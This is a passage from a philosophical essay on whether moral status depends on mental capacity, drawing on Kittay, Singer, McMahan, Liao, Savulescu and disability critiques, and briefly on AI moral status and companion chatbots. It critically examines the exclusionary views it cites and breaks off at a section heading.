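*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence published in January 2025 by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture, says that human dignity comes from being created in the image of God. In the Church's view, no community confers this dignity, and it does not depend on a person's skills or achievements. An unborn child or an unconscious patient has it as fully as anyone else. The note also warns that people who equate human intelligence too closely with AI may come to value one another for the work they can do. Vallor makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's definition of AGI. Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

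This view is attractive because, if God gives people their worth, no parent or government can take it away. Kittay's abandoned infant and Menkiti's child would both keep theirs. But an unbeliever needs some other reason to accept the view. The theology also has an internal difficulty, because Christian thinkers have often located the image of God in human reason. *Antiqua et nova* keeps the description of humans as rational, but extends the term to loving, choosing and desiring, and connects it with human nature rather than individual performance. A critic can ask why a nature that most humans express should give equal worth to someone who cannot express it.

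Law can secure equal standing without settling this argument. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people the same legal capacity as others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and exercise them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. States must provide the support people need to exercise their rights, and safeguards against abuse. Under such a rule, Virginia could not have sterilized Carrie Buck without her consent simply by calling her feeble-minded.

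In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 to mean that a state may not remove someone's legal capacity because they make decisions badly. The committee said states should replace guardians who decide what is in a person's best interests with supporters who follow that person's will and preferences. If nobody can find out what the person wants, the supporter should act on the best interpretation of their will. Not every state accepts this, and Canada reserved the right to keep using substitute decision-makers in appropriate circumstances.

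The strict reading is hardest to apply to someone like Sesha. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers compare a supporter to an artificial limb, because the supporter can do part of a person's thinking without replacing that person's ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear in what sense the decision is still the disabled person's own if the supporter does all of the thinking. Even so, the committee's rule, unlike CEV, directs the supporter to the wishes and pleasures Sesha actually has.

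### Is favouring humans a prejudice?

Singer, like Bostrom, rejects speciesism and compares it with racism. A racist treats skin colour as if it mattered morally, and someone who protects every human but not animals with the same abilities seems to treat ancestry the same way. This objection applies to any theory that holds that being human is enough for a higher moral status.

Kittay replies that racists do more than favour their own group. They also claim that only their group has certain admirable traits, and use this claim to justify keeping power and resources for themselves. By this measure, a philosopher who looks for the inner property that separates "us" from "them" resembles a racist more than a person who is loyal to the human family does. Her argument has some historical support, since Sepúlveda and the eugenicists both appealed to differences in mental ability. But someone who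 favoured white people out of loyalty alone, without claiming that they were cleverer or better, would still be a racist.

In a 2017 lecture she added that races are social constructions, while species are not. Eckstrand (2017), in *Eastern APA 2017*, reports that she considers this a reason people may favour their own species. It is a weak reason, because people who share a blood group also belong to a natural category, and nobody thinks this entitles them to neglect everyone else.

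Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, defended what he called "the human prejudice". He argued that there is no point of view outside human life from which anyone could rank the world's inhabitants, and that even the value we place on reason reflects human concerns. He also noted that people widely accept "she is a human being" as a reason in itself, whereas even racists usually support appeals to race with claims about people's traits. McMahan objects that being human is not a source of identity in the way that nationality is, because nobody's sense of who they are depends on not being a rabbit. Williams might answer that we would feel our common humanity more strongly if another species could argue with us.

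Williams explains well why people care about other humans, but it is less clear that he justifies giving animals a lower status. Parents may spend far more on their own child than on a neighbour's, but they may not experiment on the neighbour's child. In the same way, loyalty to humanity could justify doing more for humans without justifying much of what humans do to animals. Kittay partly agrees, since she believes that animals have a dignity suited to their own way of life, "neither a lesser nor greater" one, so that respecting a tiger may mean giving it room to hunt. Martinič wants her to extend her account of relationships to animals, since people care for them too.

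Pets are a particular difficulty for Kittay. Many owners treat a dog as family, nurse it when it is sick and mourn it when it dies, yet she denies that this gives the dog the same status as her daughter. Häyry (2016), in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, concludes that Kittay begins with the conviction that all humans are moral equals and that animals are not, then picks out the relationships that fit, so relationships are not really the basis of her argument. Häyry does not dispute her practical conclusions about disabled people.

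This diagnosis is persuasive, but Kittay is not alone in relying on convictions. Häyry points out that practically nobody would let people kill healthy babies whose parents had abandoned them, and that McMahan also tries to accommodate the common intuition that killing an infant is worse than abortion. *On the very idea of criteria for personhood* defends a related conviction by arguing that we normally recognise a human being as a person before we look for signs of self-consciousness, and that this recognition helps us to see and interpret those signs.

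That idea has some practical support. People who work with those who seem unable to communicate often report noticing more of their wishes and moods over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests presuming that every human has full moral status, partly because wrongly denying it would be terrible and partly because people may develop further when others treat them as able to respond. But a presumption based on the risk of error would weaken if tests improved, and the entry acknowledges that the argument about development still leaves out humans who cannot respond socially at all.

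### Bonds with machines

The view that relationships can make someone a person may seem to extend to chatbots. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) propose basing an AI system's degree of moral consideration on its relationships with people, because nobody can verify whether a machine has experiences. They do not claim that present systems are conscious. One of their cases is Replika, a companion app that Italian regulators banned in 2023 after users reported emotional dependence and grief. They also cite a Harvard Business School study that found users' mental health worsened because of changes the company made to its chatbots' personalities.

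The harm in these examples was to the users, and a regulator could protect them without giving the app any moral status. Kittay's account of care also requires more than attachment. A carer serves someone else's well-being, and if a chatbot has no experiences, it probably has no well-being to serve. This answer brings back a small part of the capacity view, because it depends on whether things can go well or badly for the machine itself.

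Attachment would also be a dangerous test because companies can design products to encourage it. Pasandi and Pasandi cite an experiment in which 1,163 participants gave an AI more moral consideration if it had a body, behaved helpfully, made its own decisions and expressed emotion. If such responses decided who was a person, a company could create persons by designing products with these traits, while a disabled woman who rarely showed emotion might lose standing.

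Kittay's 2021 position avoids this result because it makes being born to human parents sufficient for full moral status, and people's affection for a chatbot does not meet that condition. Human birth is not necessary, so an animal or a conscious machine might qualify in some other way. Singer's question remains, because a human with very limited abilities is still guaranteed full moral status, while an animal with the same abilities is not.

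## Does a standard based on mental capacity exclude people with cognitive disabilities?

Critics who say that capacity tests shut out disabled people, and philosophers such as Singer who say that we treat animals inconsistently, rely on the same short argument:

1. A being has full moral status only if it has a certain mental capacity, C.
2. Some human beings lack C.
3. Therefore, some human beings lack full moral status.

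The capacity C could be reason, self-awareness or something else. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Singer accepts the conclusion. Critics of the capacity view find it so repugnant that they reject premise 1. Other philosophers look for a capacity that every human being has. Finding one would make premise 2 false and preserve both the capacity view and human equality.

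### An IQ of 20

The theologian Joseph Fletcher listed the marks of a human being in *Indicators of Humanhood* (1972) and returned to the subject in 1979. *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature* (Macklin, 1983) quotes the later version, which has fifteen positive indicators, beginning with minimum intelligence and including self-awareness, a sense of time, curiosity and concern for others. Fletcher considered anyone who scored below 40 on the Stanford-Binet IQ test "questionably a person", and anyone below 20 "not a person". He wrote that "idiots", an old clinical label for people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, lacked "any mind at all".

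Fletcher wanted doctors to use the list in decisions about abortion, euthanasia, surgery and the care of children. Macklin observes that he never clearly said what doctors might do to people who failed it, but that such people could at best expect to be treated as animals are. Fletcher rejected the language of rights and judged actions by their consequences. Macklin thinks that sacrificing someone for the greater good seems less unsavoury once a theory defines the victim as a nonperson.

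Even someone who firmly holds the capacity view should reject Fletcher's cut-off. A very low score shows that a person could not do the test, but a person who cannot speak or point may understand far more than the score suggests, so it doesn't show that they have no mind. The cut-off also conflicts with the rest of the list, which includes the ability to relate to other people. Kittay's daughter Sesha forms deep attachments, so she has that ability whatever she would score.

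Other philosophers of the period did not use IQ, but their standards were just as demanding. Michael Tooley held that a being has a serious right to life only if it has a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences. Newborns have no such concept, and Tooley accepted that killing a newborn could be permissible. He dismissed people's horror at this as a taboo. Mary Anne Warren's standard, which included reasoning and self-awareness, also excluded newborns, but she still wanted to condemn infanticide, on the grounds that other people would like to adopt the baby and that most of us would rather pay for orphanages than see unwanted infants killed. These reasons, as Macklin notes, concern the feelings of adults rather than the interests of the baby, so they would not protect an infant in a society that disliked babies.

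### What Singer and McMahan claim

Singer (2009), in *Speciesism and moral status*, starts from the common beliefs that all human life is of equal value and that humans have a higher moral status than animals. He rejects species as a justification for the second belief. The obvious alternative is superior intelligence, but some people with profound cognitive disabilities are no more intelligent than many animals. He concludes that we should give up the belief in equal human value and adopt a graduated view of moral status that applies to both humans and animals.

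Singer's claim is about the value of lives. He has long held that equal interests deserve equal weight, so a disabled woman's toothache matters as much to him as a professor's. But if the value of a life rises with mental capacity, the lives of ordinary adults can be ranked too, not just the cases he has in mind, unless some further principle prevents it.

In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, Jeff McMahan writes about a smaller group, human beings whose mental capacities and potential are, typically from birth, no higher than those of animals such as chimpanzees. He states that his claims need not apply to anyone who has higher capacities, once had them or could develop them. This excludes nearly everyone with Down syndrome and everyone who developed dementia after an ordinary life. He questions whether the people he does discuss have the same claim as other people to inviolability and to equal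 treatment under principles of justice.

McMahan begins his case with the answers students give when he asks why it would be worse to kill one of them than a squirrel outside the window. They mention self-consciousness, language, planning and free will. He cannot recall any student answering that humans belong to the human species or have immortal souls. He thinks the students are right that our higher capacities give us a higher status. Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), an account of meeting McMahan and Singer at a conference, describes the same example. The writer disagreed with both men but gave Singer credit for sitting through two days of sessions "in a largely hostile environment".

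Kittay questions whether anyone fits McMahan's description, and whether it makes sense to say that a human has the cognition of an animal. McMahan replies that a human brain develops gradually. A fetus that has just become conscious has less capacity than an adult chimpanzee for sociality, for understanding signs and for reasoning about means and ends, and a few years later the child has more. A genetic defect or an injury could stop this development permanently at seven months of pregnancy. The person's body might then grow to adulthood while her mind stayed below the level of some animals.

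This shows convincingly that such people could exist, and probably that some do, but it does not help anyone identify them. In a footnote, McMahan mentions Kittay's observation that some people with severe limitations clearly appreciate music, and he accepts that they may fall outside his category if no animal can do this. Sesha loves music, so his argument may not apply even to her, the person readers of this debate are most likely to picture.

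McMahan also wants to close most of the gap between humans and animals by treating animals better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that traditional beliefs about animals need more revision than traditional beliefs about severely disabled people. But he doesn't think this can close the gap entirely. Most people believe it is seriously wrong to kill an anencephalic infant, who is born without most of its brain. If we extended that protection to every animal with the same capacities, it would be seriously wrong to kill an animal that could never be conscious of anything. So he would somewhat lower the status of some humans, and even a small reduction is alarming. Researchers are now allowed to do painful and lethal experiments on primates but never on disabled people, and people with a slightly lower status might lose some of that protection.

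He appears to offer a second reason to protect these people, based on their families. Parents have special duties to their disabled daughter, and strangers must respect those duties out of respect for the parents. But if her parents die or abandon her, this argument gives strangers much less reason to treat her better than an animal with similar abilities.

### Can the circle include everyone?

John Rawls suggested a way to stop a capacity view from ranking ordinary adults. If moral status is what he called a range property, everyone with enough of the relevant capacity has the same status, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it. A slow learner and a genius would therefore have equal status. This protects almost everyone with a mild or moderate cognitive disability if the threshold is low enough, but it does not protect people below the threshold. It also doesn't settle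 where the threshold should be, since an infant becomes self-aware over many months and no single day's change seems large enough to give it a right not to be killed.

One response is to base the standard on an ability that more people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several proposals, including the capacity to communicate, to care about something, and to give and receive love. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum argue that someone qualifies if they could take part in incomplete versions of ordinary human activities with a person raising them. A plausible example is a toddler who stirs an empty pan while her father cooks. The capacity to respond in this way is enough, even if no one is actually raising her. But this standard would still exclude conscious people who could never imitate such an activity. The simpler abilities raise a different problem, because dogs can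 also communicate and show affection.

A standard based on the potential to reason would cover nearly all newborns. Tooley argued against it by imagining a kitten injected with a chemical that would let it grow into a cat with the mind of an adult human. He expected readers to agree that killing the kitten would still not be wrong, although it now had the potential to reason. Readers who are unsure about the kitten may not be persuaded. Even if his argument fails, some disabled people never had the potential to reason, so the standard would exclude them. A defender could stretch "potential" to include anyone who would have been able to reason if circumstances had been different enough, but then every living thing would qualify.

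Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Surovell argue that people who could have had typical human capacities, but lost or never developed them through illness or impairment, are the moral equals of those who have them. Surovell says that disability is a matter of luck, while species membership is not. David DeGrazia asks why bad luck should confer moral status, since narrowly missing a prize does not normally entitle anyone to it. Another objection is that the argument might also cover chimpanzees. If scientists learned to enhance a chimpanzee's mind while it remained the same individual, even chimpanzees that nobody enhanced could have had human capacities.

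### The norm for the species

In Thomas Scanlon's version of the species norm, we must be able to justify our actions to any being "of a kind that is normally capable" of judging reasons, including humans who cannot reason.

In McMahan's Superchimps example, ordinary chimpanzees seem to gain moral status as Superchimps become more numerous. This is a problem for the view that status depends on what members of a species can normally do, but only if "normally" means "usually". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of this view mean what is characteristic of the species, which would not change even if most members lost the ability. That avoids the odd result, but defenders must still explain what makes a trait characteristic, if not how common it is. McMahan's more basic objection is to deriving a duty towards some individuals from facts about others who are different,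 which he calls "moral alchemy". Defenders can answer that "human being" was never a neutral biological label, and that recognising someone as human already involves seeing how we should treat them.

The species norm is also difficult to apply to machines. Chimpanzees and humans differ regardless of how biologists classify them, but an engineer can group AI systems by company, design or purpose. A very simple program might belong to a highly rational "kind" under one grouping and not under another. The norm works tolerably well for evolved species, but it would let manufacturers affect a machine's moral status by how they group their products.

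### Genes for moral agency

Liao (2008), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, offers a standard meant to include all human beings without favouring them for their species. He argues that having the genetic basis for moral agency is enough for moral status. This basis consists of the genes that normally enable someone to act on moral reasons, which must be active and working together in the organism. A person need never have been able to act morally, or even have had the potential to do so in the usual sense. A machine with a physical equivalent of these genes would also qualify.

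To support his claim that disabled people have the genetic basis for moral agency, Liao distinguishes damage to the relevant genes from damage elsewhere that stops those genes from having their usual effect. In some single-gene disorders, for example, amino acids build up and poison the brain. Many babies with these disorders develop normally if they get a special diet early enough, so they evidently had the genetic basis from the start.

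*Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account* (Grau, 2010) objects that in some disorders the genes for moral agency are not intact, and that a child's status should not depend on whether those genes are missing or just prevented from working. Grau imagines a girl, Betsy, whose intelligence is permanently too low for moral agency because her parent was exposed to radiation. Her doctors first report that her genes for moral agency are intact but that something else prevents them from working. Months later they discover that the laboratory mixed up the results. Betsy is missing one of the essential genes, and another child has the intact set. Both girls have the same capacity to feel and understand, but Liao's standard guarantees rights only to the other child.

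Grau also imagines a lawnmower that has a working physical equivalent of the genes. Damage to its other parts has left it permanently unable to think or feel. Under the account, this lawnmower would have rights and would take priority over a gorilla and perhaps over Betsy. Grau suspects that the account is wrong to value the genes themselves, because they matter for the moral agency they usually produce, just as a recipe matters for the meal.

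Liao could say that Betsy might qualify in some other way, since he presents his condition as sufficient rather than necessary. But if she qualifies because she is human, the genes add little to the explanation of who has rights. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) maintains that none of Grau's objections undermines the account, and he criticises Grau's preference for giving rights to all humans because of their species. Still, Betsy's case is hard to dismiss. The lawnmower is so bizarre that our reactions to it may be unreliable, but doctors could really face two children like these. Many people will also find the account hard to accept because nearly all human embryos have the genes. Its supporters therefore can't defend abortion by arguing that the embryo lacks rights, only by arguing that a woman may withdraw the support of her body.

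### Feeling instead of thinking

A standard based on sentience directly includes Betsy. It also doesn't have to explain why an unused set of genes should matter, because pain matters to whoever feels it. It probably excludes only one sizeable group of living human newborns, anencephalic infants.

But a standard based on sentience alone does not guarantee people equal treatment. Some philosophers who believe that all sentient beings have the same moral status also think we should give more weight to stronger interests. Suppose a fire traps two women, one of whom has detailed plans for the next forty years, while the other lives almost entirely in the present. On this view, a firefighter who can reach only one should save the first woman if she has a stronger interest in surviving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of equality "cold comfort" to people who want to defend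 the equal standing of all human beings.

Defenders can avoid that result by giving every sentient being the same right to life, but then mice would have that right too. They could instead give it only to sentient humans, but then sentience no longer explains why the disabled woman has more protection than a mouse.

### Five beings and four standards

The table shows how the main standards apply to five cases. In it, "reason" means a typical adult's ability to govern their own conduct by thinking about it, and "relationship" means a tie to human beings.

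| | Reason | Sentience | Human species | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes, by birth |
| Adult with profound cognitive disability | Little or none | Yes | Yes | Yes, by birth |
| Chimpanzee | Some, but below the bar | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Possibly sentient AI | Possibly | Unknown | No | Some users feel attached to it |
| Posthuman | Yes | Yes, if conscious | Depends on how much has changed | Probably, if it has human parents or friends |

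If moral status requires reason, a calculating machine with no feelings could have a stronger claim than a baby. A standard based on sentience protects babies and adults with cognitive disabilities, but it makes it hard to justify giving chimpanzees a lower status, and it makes the status of AI depend on whether AI is conscious, which nobody can yet determine. A standard based on relationships protects the same babies and adults if birth is enough to establish the relationship, as Kittay holds. If actual affection is required, the standard may not protect those who receive none, and chatbots could meet it because people grow fond of them too.

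Species membership is a simple standard. Tabachnick's *The Blurred Line Between Therapy and Enhancement* explains that human rights are equal partly because people cannot be more or less human. CEV, the AI-safety proposal to consult everyone now alive, uses the same standard and therefore includes disabled people. But species membership could exclude a posthuman who thinks and suffers like everyone else. Human rights documents also have not always kept species membership separate from reason. The first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that all human beings "are endowed with reason and conscience", which is not true of some of the people it protects.

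Most people would probably want to give full status to the newborn, the disabled adult and the posthuman, but not to the chimpanzee. No single column of the table produces this result, but a rule with two routes to full status does, such as one that includes any being that can reason and also anyone born of human parents. Scanlon comes close to this when he says that being "of human born" is a strong reason for giving someone the same status as other humans. McMahan writes that if people with radical limitations have our status, high mental capacities may be sufficient for it but cannot be necessary.

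A two-route rule is weak in that it looks like a list of the beings we already wanted to include. Anyone who adopts it must explain why two such different properties should give the same rights, and must still answer Singer's challenge to the second route.

Critics of transhumanism often fail to distinguish using mental capacity to include beings from using it to exclude them. Hughes and Bostrom mostly appeal to capacities to argue that enhanced people, apes or machines should be included. This threatens Sesha only if they also require those capacities of everyone. A transhumanist who wanted to reassure disabled people could say that reason is one way to qualify, but that no human being needs it. Bostrom's list of factors that may together determine a being's status allows this position but does not guarantee it.

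### Could someone outrank us?

McMahan says that our higher capacities make us "beings of a higher sort, with higher worth" than squirrels. If that explanation is right, a posthuman whose mind exceeded ours by as much as ours exceeds a squirrel's should have higher worth than we do. Able philosophers would then be in the position that the capacity view now assigns to people with the most severe cognitive disabilities.

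The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement would create a higher moral status. He tentatively prefers theories that base status on respect for a capacity such as self-government, which a person either has or lacks. An enhanced judge might weigh evidence much better than an ordinary one, but both can act on reasons, so both deserve the same respect. Rawls's circle leads to the same conclusion, since a posthuman would only be further inside it.

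Theories that base status on interests give less protection. McMahan argues that animals lack the capacities for many of the best things in human life, such as knowledge or friendships of deep mutual understanding. Posthumans might enjoy goods that we lack the capacities for, and so have more to lose by dying than we do. McMahan quotes Aristotle's remark that "no one would choose to live with the intellect of a child" for a whole lifetime, and a posthuman could say the same about living with a human intellect.

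Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, find it "suspiciously self-serving" for people to claim that humans are just above the threshold that gives them priority over every other animal, and that there is no further threshold for a superior machine to cross. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that a higher threshold exists. Someone who believes in the first threshold can point out that a being able to ask for and give reasons can make a promise or demand an apology, which a squirrel cannot. Believers in a higher status would have to name something equally important that posthumans could do and we could not. Perhaps no human could understand what that is, but that is a poor reason to give up any rights now.

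Agar thinks we could raise a being's moral status but that doing so would be wrong, because it would harm people whose own capacities had not changed. Many people accept harmful experiments on primates if the results could save human lives. If posthumans ranked as far above us as we rank ourselves above primates, they could use the same reasoning to justify experiments on humans. A person facing such an experiment could object that she thinks well enough to deserve protection, which relies on a threshold of mental capacity, or that nobody should do this to a human being, which is the argument defenders of profoundly disabled people have long used.

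### Ten million ants and a neighbour

Humans could lose priority to a large enough population of other beings, even if none of those beings individually counted for more than a human. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong start from the view that we owe beings concern in proportion to how much pleasure and pain they can feel. They consider it not unreasonable to assume that an insect can feel at least one millionth as much as the average person. There are roughly 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would count for at least as much as 10¹³ (ten trillion) people, more than a thousand times the world's population.

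In one example, a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. If each ant counts for a millionth of a person, the colony counts for as much as ten people, and you should let your neighbour die. Enough machines could also outweigh a person if each could feel a little.

The review finds that books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane all avoid drastic conclusions. Birch would have panels of citizens decide which precautions are proportionate, and the reviewers expect such panels to protect human interests. Sebo denies that humans matter more than other beings, but lets people give themselves some priority for now, partly because they need to look after themselves to help anyone else. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong do not say whether we should accept the sacrifice of human interests or treat it as proof that one of the premises is wrong.

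The premise about insects is a guess, and a much smaller fraction would change the result. If each ant counted for a billionth of a person, the ten million ants would together count for one hundredth of your neighbour. But it would be risky to base human priority on an estimate that biologists might revise. One could instead reject adding up value in this way, and hold that a person has a right to life that no number of tiny pleasures can outweigh. We would then again have to explain who has that right.

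Deciding whom to save by richness of mental life would put your neighbour ahead of any ant, but it would also count against a neighbour with a profound cognitive disability and in favour of a posthuman. People who want to put human beings ahead of both insects and superior machines therefore have good reason not to use this measure, or to use it only for beings that do not already have a right to life on other grounds.

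### What our convictions can prove

The answers McMahan's students gave are some evidence of what people believe, but his question steers them towards one answer. He asks why "those of us in the room", a group of university students, matter more than squirrels, and the most obvious difference is intellectual. If he had asked why a newborn baby matters more than a squirrel, he might have heard more about being human. McMahan allows that many of the students might have given a different explanation after more thought.

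Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argue that we can be more certain that all human beings are morally equal, and superior to other animals, than that any argument against this is sound. They take this form of argument from G. E. Moore, who thought it more certain that the external world exists than that a sceptic's premises are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Singer denies that such convictions deserve special weight, while McMahan would test even firm ones against others we hold just as deeply.

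McMahan's approach is the most reasonable. A theory that permits painful experiments on disabled people is probably wrong somewhere, even if nobody can find the mistake. But the belief that disabled people have full moral status, which has survived a great deal of argument, is more secure than the belief that animals count for much less. Most people who hold the latter belief benefit from it, as slaveholders benefited from their belief about the people they enslaved.

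Agreement on a definition of personhood does not guarantee that the definition is fair. Macklin thinks writers on personhood mostly choose a definition that fits the values they already hold, and that they are deciding who is a person rather than discovering it. She also reports the philosopher Baruch Brody's objection that if a society simply decides who is a person, a prejudiced majority can decide that a minority is not, and the minority cannot say that the majority is mistaken.

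## Does the wish to enhance people devalue disabled lives?

Someone can want fewer people to be born with a disability and still believe that disabled people have the same moral status as everyone else. The claim that a disability makes a life go worse is about well-being, meaning how good a life is for the person living it, rather than about that person's moral status. Grief makes a widow's life go worse, but nobody concludes that she matters less than other people.

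The claim about well-being implies the claim about worth only with a further premise, such as that a life with more well-being is worth more. Institutions can act on this premise without stating it. If a hospital ran short of ventilators and gave them to the patients with the best expected quality of life, many disabled patients might be put at the back of the queue. Barker and Wilson (2019) point out that past eugenic practices also targeted people whose lives others judged to be of inferior quality. It is therefore risky to make the claim about well-being carelessly.

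### Choosing the best child

The philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed the principle of *procreative beneficence* for parents who can choose between embryos, usually after in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In 2001 he said that they "should select" the child they expect to have the best life. He and Guy Kahane later put it more cautiously in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*. In this version, prospective parents "have a significant moral reason" to choose, from the children they could have, the one who "can be expected to enjoy the most well-being", given "his or her genetic endowment".

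Savulescu's principle states a significant moral reason, which other reasons can outweigh, and he also believes in a right to procreative liberty. The principle does not rank people who already exist. He applies it to much more than disease. As the philosopher Melinda Hall recounts in *Vile Sovereigns in Bioethical Debate* (2013), he includes asthma, bad temper and above all intelligence, which he thinks helps people to live well on most accounts of a good life. He and Kahane define disability by its effects on well-being, which depend on the person and the circumstances. On this definition, deafness need not be a disability if it does not make a person's life worse.

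On Savulescu's view, other people's prejudices can determine which child parents should have. He accepts that parents in a society that favours men have a good reason to choose a boy, although he expects a shortage of girls to give parents a reason to choose girls instead before much harm is done. By the same reasoning, parents should select against a disability even if its only drawback is that employers discriminate against people who have it.

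The principle also differs from ordinary medicine. Suppose a couple has two embryos, one of which would become a deaf girl. Implanting the other would not spare the girl her deafness, because she would never exist. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* defends selection on this ground, arguing that choosing one embryo over another harms neither, unless the resulting child's life would be extremely bad. But for the same reason, parents who select cannot say they did it for the sake of the child they rejected. The burden of selection also falls on women, as the bioethicist Christine Overall complains. Savulescu writes of "couples" and barely mentions the woman who would have to go through IVF, with its expense and medical risks, to follow his advice.

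### A right to change and a right to refuse

Procreative beneficence is about choosing for somebody else, whereas *Morphological Freedom* (Sandberg, 2001) defends a right over one's own body. Sandberg argues that the rights to life and to seek happiness both require freedom, which is empty if other people control your body. If someone's pursuit of happiness requires a bodily change, their freedom must therefore include the right to make it. This is a negative right, so nobody may stop Sandberg from turning his skin green, but nobody has to help him. It also forbids forcing a change on a person who does not want it.

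Sandberg's main example of such force is a health official in a country with a national health service. New treatments can restore function to many disabled people, and the official is tempted to save money by curing them all. Some would be delighted, but others have worked for years to make the disability part of their self-image and would experience the cure as an attack on their dignity. Sandberg thinks even a ban on compulsory treatment would not protect them enough, because the official could still denounce those who refuse as irresponsible and a waste of public money. He wants the law and the public to accept a right to have a different body. When a reader praised his "right to remain handicapped", Sandberg replied that some self-described transhumanists had made disabled people "rather angry" by not accepting that right.

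This directly answers the charge that transhumanists want to get rid of disabled people, but it gives less protection than it seems to. A wheelchair user who refuses a cure still needs ramps, and perhaps a paid assistant, and a negative right does not oblige anyone to provide them. Sandberg says only that compassion may create a duty to help. He also limits the talk to "informed consenting adults" and leaves embryos aside. A society could therefore accept both his right and Savulescu's principle, and leave living deaf people in peace while making sure that hardly any more are born.

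### Which abilities count

Hall argues that transhumanists rank the mind above the body and treat disability as a danger to escape. She quotes Bostrom's comparison of the human body to a "self-combusting paper hut" that people should leave for a more secure home. In *Second Thoughts on Disability and Enhancement*, she maintains that arguments for radical enhancement link disability with risk and depend on denigrating disabled lives. In her view, Bostrom and Savulescu claim unearned authority to judge which lives are worth living.

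Bostrom could reply that everyone lives in the paper hut, including Olympic athletes. One can also believe that greater abilities would make life better without believing that life with fewer is not worth living. Hall herself calls the judgement she finds in Bostrom implicit. She is more persuasive about dependence. She argues that everyone relies on other people, but that society hides this in some cases and exposes it in others, and that Bostrom treats independence as normal and preferable. So a woman who will always need care can have full moral status and still seem like an example of what the movement hopes to leave behind. Dede (2021), in *Inequality and Discrimination in Biomedical Enhancement*, similarly objects that advocates of enhancement equate a good life with control and a wide range of choices.

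Disabled people do not all agree with Hall. She mentions Gregor Wolbring, a disabled scholar and activist who identifies as a transhumanist and hopes that a greater variety of bodies will weaken prejudice. The philosopher David Wasserman fears that new enhancements could strengthen prejudice by encouraging people to rank abilities. Hall wants a version of enhancement that includes disabled people and accepts the risks of having a body.

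Levin (2024) argues in *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical* that advocates of radical enhancement prize too narrow a set of abilities, "above all, cognitive ability and lifespan". They assume that if an ability is good, more of it is better and the maximum is best. Levin thinks that they, like the wider culture, refuse to accept human vulnerability, and that this refusal encourages people to look down on anyone who reminds them of it, such as the old and the frail. Her evidence from the wider culture includes women in their twenties who have cosmetic procedures to prevent signs of ageing.

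Transhumanists want to improve more than this suggests. Bostrom, for example, includes emotional capacities. If the maximum is the standard, every person alive today falls so far short of it that the difference between a professor and a man with Down syndrome looks small. But that is little comfort if the resources go to whatever raises the maximum. Levin's point about contempt is a prediction about psychology, and it need not hold, since a person can dread dementia and still be devoted to a parent who has it.

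In *Disabling Intelligences* (2025), Rua Williams extends the criticism to the AI industry, arguing that the harms of AI fall so consistently on disabled and racialised people because a eugenicist mindset still influences companies and personal relationships. The pattern of harm alone does not prove that mindset. An employer might buy a cheap hiring program that rejects applicants with unusual speech because its developers never tested it on them. Those applicants would still lose the job unfairly, whatever the company intended.

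### "We do not want any more like you"

Philosophers have paid most attention to the *expressivist objection*, which is that selecting against disability sends a hurtful message to living disabled people. *Hostile environments?* quotes Susan Wendell's version of the message, "we do not want any more like you". The bioethicist Adrienne Asch argued that prenatal tests let a single trait stand in for a whole child. Magnusson (2025), in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, repeats Asch's comparison with a professor who dismisses a student because of the student's appearance.

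The usual reply is that parents can have many motives. A couple may fear that they cannot cope or that their marriage will suffer, and Bonnie Steinbock points out that it "does not follow that they value less the lives of existing persons with disabilities". Allen Buchanan adds that we want to prevent disabilities because we care about the opportunities of the people who would have them. Few people think that vaccination insults the sick, or that taking folic acid in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida insults people born with it.

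Magnusson finds these replies incomplete. Parents' actual reasons for choosing matter, and some parents may have a mistaken picture of disabled people's lives. If I miss my uncle's birthday party because I cannot stand him, it is irrelevant that I could have missed it because of illness. The comparison with medicine also fails, because selection replaces one person with another, while treating a cancer patient does not. Some people, particularly in the Deaf community, regard their condition as part of who they are.

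Magnusson's own argument concerns governments more than parents. A state should treat all citizens with equal concern and respect, and its laws can fail to do so whatever legislators intended. Racially segregated washrooms would have been demeaning even if equally clean. If a government offered a test for achondroplasia, the most common cause of dwarfism, people with dwarfism could reasonably take the offer as a sign that society would prefer to be without them, because many of their disadvantages come from stigma and poor accommodation. Testing for Tay-Sachs disease is different because the disease gives a child a short life of great suffering, which parents have a legitimate interest in avoiding.

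This is the most convincing form of the objection, and it makes the answer depend on facts about each condition. Dwarfism is a less clear case than Magnusson suggests, because it can also cause sleep apnoea and other medical problems unrelated to stigma. Asch wanted doctors to change how they talk about disability and to tell prospective parents more about what living with it is like, but she did not want to restrict parents' options.

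### Is disability a mere difference?

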